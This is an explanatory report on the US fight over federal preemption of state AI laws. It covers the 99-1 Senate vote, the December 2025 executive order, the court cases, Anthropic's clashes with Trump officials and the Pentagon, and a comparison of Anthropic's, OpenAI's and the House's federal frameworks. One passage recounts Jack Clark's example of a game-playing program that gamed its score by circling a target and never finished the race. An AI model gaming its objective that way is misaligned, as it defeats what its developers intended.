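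The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits opposition from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. It mentions no AI company. Cantwell's office wrote this account, so it emphasises the coalition she worked with. But Cruz, who had good reason to name a hostile company, blamed others instead. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* lists China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups among those he accused.

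The Republican senators who made the moratorium hard to pass also had different concerns from Amodei's. According to Axios (2025), they wanted to keep their states' AI laws and worried about their states' broadband grants. Blackburn, who ended the compromise when she changed her mind, talked about children and artists. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect performers from AI copies of their voices.

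Anthropic's clearest contribution was to break with other large technology companies, which had pushed for the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. Because Dario Amodei heads a leading AI developer, his essay made it harder to claim that the whole industry needed the moratorium. That may have helped the moratorium's opponents, but there is no public evidence that it changed a senator's vote. In October, Amodei described Anthropic's role modestly, writing that the company "and many other organizations" had disagreed with the proposal.

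Senators were also less opposed to preemption than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn failed, and he soon returned to the idea.

### From the defence bill to an executive order

Cruz pledged to bring the proposal back and published a legislative framework for AI in September 2025. That month, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium with a federal plan for AI leadership. House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress almost always passes it. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

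President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It called for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws while protecting children, copyright, free expression and community safety, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*. Only Congress could enact that standard. In the meantime, the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states.

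**Litigation.** The Commerce Department reviews state AI laws and refers those it considers too burdensome to a Justice Department task force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi set up on 9 January 2026. The task force can sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force does not by itself override any state law. Companies must keep obeying a challenged law unless a court blocks it or the state changes it.

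The executive order restricts broadband money for states that do not comply with the national policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate had removed a similar condition from the budget bill five months earlier. The order's condition has a weaker legal basis than the bill's, because Congress controls federal spending and an agency can add conditions to a grant only if a statute allows it. But a state that needs the money may change its law rather than spend years in court.

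Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill six days later to block federal spending on the order.

Anthropic's main objection to the moratorium also applies to the order, which targeted state laws before any federal safety rules existed to replace them. The company continued preparing to comply with California's SB 53. Eight days after Trump signed the order, it published its compliance framework for the law and called for a similar federal one.

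### What has happened in court

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. The law required developers of AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). That argument would be of little use against SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination.

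xAI also made a broader argument under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade even when Congress has not acted. It complained that the law applied to any AI system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer was based. This is the constitutional version of the patchwork argument, and companies could use it against frontier laws too. It faces a serious obstacle, however. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states, and it rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere.

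Colorado repealed its law and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules that take effect in 2027. Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*, attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted from Colorado's legislature, but the repeal does not show that other states' AI laws are unconstitutional.

xAI did less well in a separate case in which it sued Minnesota over a ban on software that creates fake nude images. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to block the ban while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists this as a private challenge, not a Justice Department case. xAI has appealed.

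## The dispute with Trump administration officials

The disagreement over state AI laws became a public quarrel in October 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. The company clashed with the government twice more in 2026, over military contracts and over exports. By December it was working with the White House on a safety accord, but a senior Pentagon official still called it a supply chain risk.

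### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a conference talk. He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes or a lampshade when he switched on the light. With AI, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He expected the technology to advance further than almost anyone predicted, and said he was "deeply afraid".

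One reason was that developers struggle to specify what they want from an AI system. In 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It got a high score by circling back to hit the same target repeatedly, setting its boat on fire each time, and never finished the race. Clark thought that training a language model to be helpful posed the same problem. He also worried that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software that trains their successors.

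Clark wanted the public to force companies like his to release information, such as data on AI's effects on employment and on models whose goals differ from what people intended. He did not mention SB 53 or any other state law. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could read that as a plan to regulate through fear.

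Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks had called job losses and loss of control over AI "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But he thought Anthropic exaggerated these risks far beyond the evidence, and he suspected the company had an agenda.

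Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that adopting them early could prevent the kind of restrictive reaction the nuclear industry had faced. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reported that he also asked whether Sacks had published a proposal for federal regulation. The administration's position was weak on this point, since it had supported the moratorium without proposing a federal safety standard.

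The argument then became more political. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, a Bloomberg column (Lee, 2025), presented the company as a victim of its principles. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. He said the company had chosen to position itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). CryptoRank reported that his examples included Amodei's support for Kamala Harris in 2024 and Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord".

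Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also defended Anthropic, according to Market Briefs.

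### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei answered a week after Sacks's first post, without naming him. Much of Amodei's statement lists ways in which the company and the administration agreed or worked together:

- The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million, and the company offered Claude to federal agencies for $1.
- Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported his efforts to expand energy supply.
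- It had joined a White House pledge on AI in healthcare and supported the administration's task force on AI education.
- It preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.
- It wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

Only one of these points concerned regulation of AI developers. Both sides wanted a national standard, but the administration was willing to suspend state laws before Congress had written one. They also disagreed about how to stay ahead of China. In its response to the Action Plan that July, Anthropic had called strict export controls a crucial next step. Amodei cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies in opposing sales of advanced chips to China.

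Amodei responded to the charge that Anthropic was harming start-ups by saying that tens of thousands of them were its customers and that damaging them would make no sense. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it does not cover those that train competing models, which Anthropic might benefit from slowing down. For those, Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. Anthropic did suggest a revenue threshold in July 2025, although its example was about $100 million.

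Amodei also rejected claims that Claude was politically biased. He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found an earlier Claude model less biased than most competitors' models. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the whole statement as an attempt to placate the administration. The statement was conciliatory in tone, but Amodei did not withdraw his support for SB 53 or his opposition to the moratorium.

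### Who was responsible for the state bills

The history of the main frontier bills contradicts Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation.

| Bill | Who introduced or sponsored it | Anthropic's part by October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Senator Scott Wiener, with three advocacy groups as sponsors | Withheld support, asked for many changes, then judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
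| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Wiener, with Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as sponsors | Published a similar proposal in July and endorsed the bill five days before the final vote |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Assembly member Alex Bores | Took no official position, while Clark publicly criticised the bill |

Anthropic had fully endorsed only SB 53 when Sacks made his accusation. Legislators in other states, such as Sarah Lightner in Michigan, were also acting on their own initiative.

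The phrase "state regulatory frenzy" also suggests much more than frontier bills. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and most state AI laws deal with subjects such as health care, employment and elections. Even if Anthropic deserved all the credit for SB 53, it would be responsible for only one of those 131 laws.

Sacks could reply that Anthropic helped to defeat the moratorium, which would have suspended nearly all of these laws, though there is no public evidence that the company changed a vote. His charge fits Anthropic's conduct in 2026 somewhat better, because by then it was backing audits in Illinois and paying for a poll in support of safety rules in Massachusetts. But it was one of several supporters of bills that others had introduced.

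### What the officials feared

The White House argued that 50 sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). These concerns apply no matter who wrote the bills, and the burden of following different rules is heaviest for small companies.

Sacks and his allies also suspected that some regulators wanted only a few AI companies to exist. In December 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden officials had planned to confine AI to a handful of large companies under government control, and that his team had been warned against funding start-ups. Sacks later complained that Anthropic had hired the officials responsible, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Outsiders cannot check Andreessen's account, because he was describing private conversations. Hiring former officials also does not commit a company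 to their plans, and Amodei had said that Anthropic hired from both parties. But an investor who believed Andreessen would have reason to suspect that safety rules were a step towards the plan he described.

Many start-ups build their models by downloading one whose developer has published its weights and training it further on their own data. In July 2026, Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, named Thinking Machines and the coding-software maker Cursor, which had both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He argued that branding models like theirs as products of intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

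This argument is better than the complaint about compliance costs, because a start-up that is exempt from the rules may still lose the model it planned to build on. However, the state laws that Anthropic supported do not restrict anyone's use of Chinese open models, so the argument applies to other policies.

Sacks was concerned about China because he considered it the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Krishnan warned that overregulation could let China take the lead. He also correctly noted that California can influence AI development nationwide, but SB 53 is unlikely to slow developers much, because it mostly requires disclosure.

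### Military contracts and the supply chain designation

The $200 million Pentagon agreement that Amodei had cited in October led to a much more damaging dispute. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove these restrictions, and Amodei refused. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*.

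In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and stopped other defence contractors from using its technology. The company said this lost it billions of dollars in business, although no court has confirmed the figure.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the department's reasoning on CNBC in November. He said weapons developers are part of the military's supply chain, so a supplier that forbids weapons development is a risk to it (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). This is a sensible reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for Trump's wider ban, which covered agencies that have nothing to do with weapons. The military also kept using Claude during operations in Iran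 after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation violated the First Amendment and that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of the company. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's restrictions posed a national security risk, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

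On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had extended a law meant for hostile foreign actors to any government contractor, and had let the Pentagon act without first following a procedure, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The argument did not involve state AI laws, but the case gave Anthropic direct experience of officials using a broad statute against it in a way it had not expected.

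### The export restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to disable the Mythos model for all users for two weeks. On 26 June, the department told Anthropic it would relax the controls. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* described the removal of the limits on both models as the end of a weeks-long dispute.

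The government probably imposed the restrictions partly out of concern about the models' capabilities, since it treated OpenAI cautiously too. On the day Commerce announced the change, OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic faced a legal restriction.

The restrictions also created a problem for the Trump administration, which wanted other countries to rely on American AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign governments and companies might decide not to build on models that Washington could suddenly withdraw. By August, the British government was studying how losing access would affect its economy and security.

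The dispute therefore gave Anthropic its own reasons to want a federal statute. If Congress specified when officials could restrict a model and what they had to prove, a developer could prepare for an order and challenge it in court. The dispute could also make the company wary of a statute that let officials block models at their discretion.

### The administration's turn to model testing

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that required AI companies to test models for safety and share the results with the government before release. His officials reconsidered after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic released it to only a few companies. The administration then considered forming a working group that could design a government review of new models, according to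 Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Mythos weakened Sacks's claim that Anthropic's warnings went beyond the evidence, at least on cyberattacks, but it did not show that the company was right about mass unemployment or loss of control. Mythos also made Anthropic more useful to the government. In April, Amodei met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss cybersecurity and AI safety. An official told Axios that "every agency" except the Defense Department wanted to use the company's tools, according to Financial Express's *White House-Anthropic meeting ‘productive and constructive’*.

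*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This was more control over releases than any of the state laws it had criticised imposed, because SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Sacks still opposed a permanent approval system. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

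Whether Sacks is right depends on how many models an agency has to test and how quickly it can test them. If each test takes 60 days and the agency has staff to test two models at once, it can clear about 12 a year. If developers submit 20 a year, the backlog grows by eight annually, and start-ups that want to build on the newest models also have to wait. The agency could avoid this by hiring more testers or by testing only the few most powerful models.

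Sacks was reacting to a post on X in which Amodei defended Anthropic against criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that the company tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided with Amodei and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants do not need a government test for each new dish. Kahn made a stronger point about China, noting that some of its rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones, so Chinese developers do not operate without constraints.

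Sacks continued his criticism in September, after the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off new calls for regulation. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

### The September accord and the state of relations

Other officials had become friendlier. PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026) reported that in June, while the export restrictions were still in force, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly". On 1 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration trusted the company again. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he told Axios, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic is back on Trump's ‘right side’ after Pentagon feud, Lutnick says*. The next day, he introduced Tom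 Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, to an international audience at a G20 meeting. Lutnick's explanation suggests that the company's standing depended on doing what officials wanted, and so would be insecure if their demands changed.

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls and use outside auditors.

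Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for adding controls that stop models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways" |
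| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

Under these dates, the accord could bring in outside auditors a year sooner than Illinois's SB 315, whose audits do not begin until 2028. It also covers Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. But the Illinois law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and the state can enforce them. The White House's list of deadlines includes no penalties and no duty to publish the auditors' findings. The accord also leaves state laws in place.

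The Pentagon disagreed with the White House about Anthropic. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for war or supply chain work. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic attended a White House meeting on the accord.

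## The conditions on which Anthropic would accept preemption

Anthropic would accept federal preemption under certain conditions. In July 2025, it asked for a single national transparency standard. By June 2026, it wanted Congress to do much more before overriding any state law, including giving the government a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

### The four conditions

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June 2026. In it, Anthropic (2026) set four conditions for preemption:

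- Congress must first enact a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" on catastrophic risk.
- The federal law may displace state law only in functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators or closely related reporting.
- If the reach of the preemption clause is unclear, courts should leave the state law in place.
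- Complying with the federal law must not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption in its favour under state law.

Without a strong federal law, states would keep their full power to legislate. In a shorter summary, Anthropic called for "surgical" preemption that would leave subjects such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

Anthropic also asked that courts not infer preemption where Congress had not stated it. The Supreme Court inferred preemption in this way in *Geier*, the airbag case. A clear instruction from Congress would make such rulings less likely, though courts would probably still set aside a state law that made it impossible to obey the federal one.

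The condition on immunity would rule out a federal version of the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. After a disaster, victims could still sue for negligence under state law, and the developer could not win simply by showing that it had followed the federal rules.

### Why Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's change of position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework. He repeated the company's 2024 argument that detailed rules written too early might miss the most important risks. He added, based on Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, that a company with a fixed list of requirements could spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. He saw transparency rules as a way to gather evidence for better laws later.

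By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He also pointed out that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after.

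This evidence is strong for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons and loss of control, Amodei mostly extrapolated from the general trend. Still, Mythos alone shows why disclosure may not be enough. Anthropic limited its release, but SB 53 would not have let California stop a less cautious developer from accurately reporting the same abilities in its own model and then releasing it to everyone.

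Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block or reverse a release.

### What the framework would require

The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it could reach many more models. The financial test is narrower in one respect, because it counts only AI revenue. A retailer with $10 billion in sales but little AI business could fall outside the framework, while SB 53 would treat it as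 a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model.

**Testing and disclosure.** Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify their compliance every year. When they released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards, they would also have to publish a system card describing the model's tests, abilities and limits.

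Developers would publish a risk report every six months covering all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. It would describe the threats, the safeguards and the risk that remains. Developers could redact secrets, but readers should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. SB 53 sets no comparable standard.

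**Independent evaluation.** Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one outside evaluator that has no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the developer's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims about risk.

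Anthropic acknowledged that a mature field of evaluators does not exist yet. It suggested that the government could license and rate evaluators. In high-stakes cases, the government could assign highly rated ones at random so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. Companies could also pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on a single client.

**Security.** Developers would have to protect their model weights and training systems from outside attackers and their own staff. They would regularly test these defences by trying to break them, and tell the government what kinds of weaknesses they found. Evaluators with access to models with weakened safeguards would also need strong security.

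**Blocking.** Anthropic offered its ideas on stopping dangerous models as "possible approaches", not as firm recommendations. A government agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

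If an evaluator found that a released model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the agency could seek a fine, or an order stopping the developer from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem. In an extreme case, the agency could restrict use of the released model. Anthropic suggested several limits on this power, such as requiring the agency to go to court and barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency could not act if the evaluator had found little risk, even if the agency's scientists disagreed.

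Such limits would protect developers from arbitrary orders. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 with no prior independent evaluation or court hearing. But the limits would also make the quality of the evaluators very important. The framework also would not require an evaluator to finish its work before a release, whereas an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the aviation agency has certified it.

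### The House draft and OpenAI's blueprint

Two other proposals for a federal law had appeared in the previous eight days. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would license them and receive $100 million a year.

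Large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of enactment and have an audit twice a year. The verifier would check whether a developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the likelihood and size of each. The draft does not explain how to make that comparison. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million.

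The verifiers' reports would go to CAISI and be exempt from freedom of information requests. CAISI would publish only summaries of the findings across companies. It could not block a model, and Bullock noted that a developer might not have to do anything meaningful about a verifier's recommendations. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix this.

OpenAI's own blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as national law and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, earlier than Anthropic's framework would require. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

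OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted federal rules to accompany preemption, but they differed over how strong those rules should be and how carefully to limit preemption.

| Anthropic's condition | House draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal law as strong as its framework | Not met: no power to block models, and a higher compute threshold | Not met: the evaluator cannot block models |
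| Displaces only functions Congress takes over | Not met: displaces laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Partly met: displaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" |
| Doubt favours the states | No such rule | Not addressed |
| No immunity for compliance | Met for developers, but verifiers get broad immunity | Opposes "blanket safe harbors" |

Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiqued OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warning that Congress might preempt state laws before the federal system worked. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks that system would cover, and there are few qualified auditors. Khan also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself instead of building a private auditing industry.

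The House draft would create such a gap. If it became law on 1 January 2027, states would immediately lose the power to enforce laws on AI development, but large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire verifiers. Both the federal duties and the bar on state laws would expire on 1 January 2030, so the main safety duties could be missing for one of the three years of preemption. Anthropic's conditions do not rule this out, because they require Congress to enact a rigorous law before preemption begins, but do not require the law's duties to have taken effect by then.

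### Bullock's argument against the draft

Bullock considered the House draft the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. He thought the federal government could do much that states could not. For example, the draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish, whereas xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short framework that describes its practices only in general terms.

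Bullock objected that the preemption clause would displace far more than the laws the draft would replace. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to decide what it means. Bullock expected them to look at what a law does and not only at its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and the Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, courts might treat some state rules on chatbots for children as regulating development.

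By this reading, the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and the draft contains no equivalent federal rule. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the clause as covering frontier models, but the text covers "any artificial intelligence model". The think tank also notes that developers keep modifying models after release, which makes it hard to say where development ends.

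Bullock was even more worried that the draft would block future state laws. He expected states to pass stricter ones from 2027 to 2029 as models became more dangerous. The expiry date limits the damage, since states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the bar, but that is a long time if AI advances as quickly as Amodei expects. Bullock would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects, which is close to Anthropic's condition on scope.

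The draft had weak political support. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which had narrower preemption.

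### Who decides whether a federal law is strong enough

Anthropic did not say who would compare a federal law with its framework. Courts would not, because they apply the preemption clause Congress wrote without judging whether the federal law is good enough to justify it. Congress could appoint someone to do it. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a similar arrangement, under which a state can run its own workplace safety programme if its standards are "at least as effective" as the federal ones, and the Labor Department decides whether they are. Without such an arrangement, the condition only guides Anthropic's own advocacy, and the company decides whether a bill meets it.

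Anthropic's test for preemption is loose enough for the company to accept a weak bill or reject a good one. Suppose a bill imposed heavy fines but gave nobody the power to stop a release. The phrase "strongest measures" suggests that this bill would fail. But Anthropic asked for a power to "block or deter", and fines are a deterrent. It also wrote that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach to enforcement. Supporters of preemption may also object to a company using its own proposal as the test for when Congress should act, but this is a smaller problem, because any organisation can choose what it will support and Congress can ignore it.

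The test also compares a federal law with Anthropic's framework, not with the state laws it would displace. Those laws are stricter than the framework in some respects.

| Subject | State law | Anthropic's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life (New York) | 15 days |
| Weapons that risk assessments must cover | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (California) | Biological |
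| Checking that a developer follows its safety framework | Annual outside audit from 2028 (Illinois) | The developer's own annual certificate |
| Fine for breaking the safety framework | Up to $1 million (California) | Not listed, though a false certificate could bring a fine |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury (California) | Always reportable |
| Outside assessment of the risk itself | Not required in California, New York or Illinois | Regular, with a published review |
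| Size of fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million (New York) | Rises with global revenue |

A federal law could therefore match the framework and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one. It could also displace a rule that Anthropic supports. The Massachusetts proposal that the company had backed by September would require an outside evaluation every four months, while the framework requires only that evaluations be regular. Anthropic could prevent this by adding a condition that a federal law be at least as strict as every state rule it displaces. A federal floor, which the company endorsed in November, would also prevent it.

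### An Illinois audit and a federal disclosure rule

The developer in the earlier example promised to test its model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the test. From 2028, an auditor under Illinois's SB 315 should discover this. But Congress could pass a law that requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, requires no outside checks, and bars states from regulating "safety disclosure" by frontier developers.

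Under its first condition, Anthropic should oppose the bill, because Anthropic's framework requires independent evaluation and the federal law does not. If Congress passed the bill anyway, a court would have to decide whether the Illinois audit requirement survived. The developer could argue that an audit is a form of disclosure because it ends in a published report. Illinois could answer that Congress had regulated what developers publish, not who checks it. Illinois would probably win if the statute required courts to resolve doubts in favour of the states, and the auditor would still find the skipped test. If the statute instead barred all state laws "relating to" safety disclosure, a much broader phrase, Illinois would probably lose.

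The comparison is harder if the federal law includes the audits in the House draft. A federal verifier would need a licence, visit twice a year instead of once, and judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. It would probably find the skipped test sooner, but the public might never learn about it because the report would go to CAISI, whereas Illinois has rules on publishing audit reports. The phrase "at least as strong" does not specify whether a stronger check on the developer matters more than informing the public.

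If Congress copied Anthropic's framework instead, the evaluator would publish its own view of the biological risk and might well notice that the test was missing. But it would not have to check whether the developer had kept each promise in its safety framework, as an Illinois auditor would, because the developer would certify that itself. If the law expressly reserved all outside checks on frontier developers to the federal government, it could meet Anthropic's standard for strength and still abolish the Illinois audit.

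## The draft federal bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft turned much of the company's June framework into legislative language. It would also have overridden state laws that Anthropic had supported.

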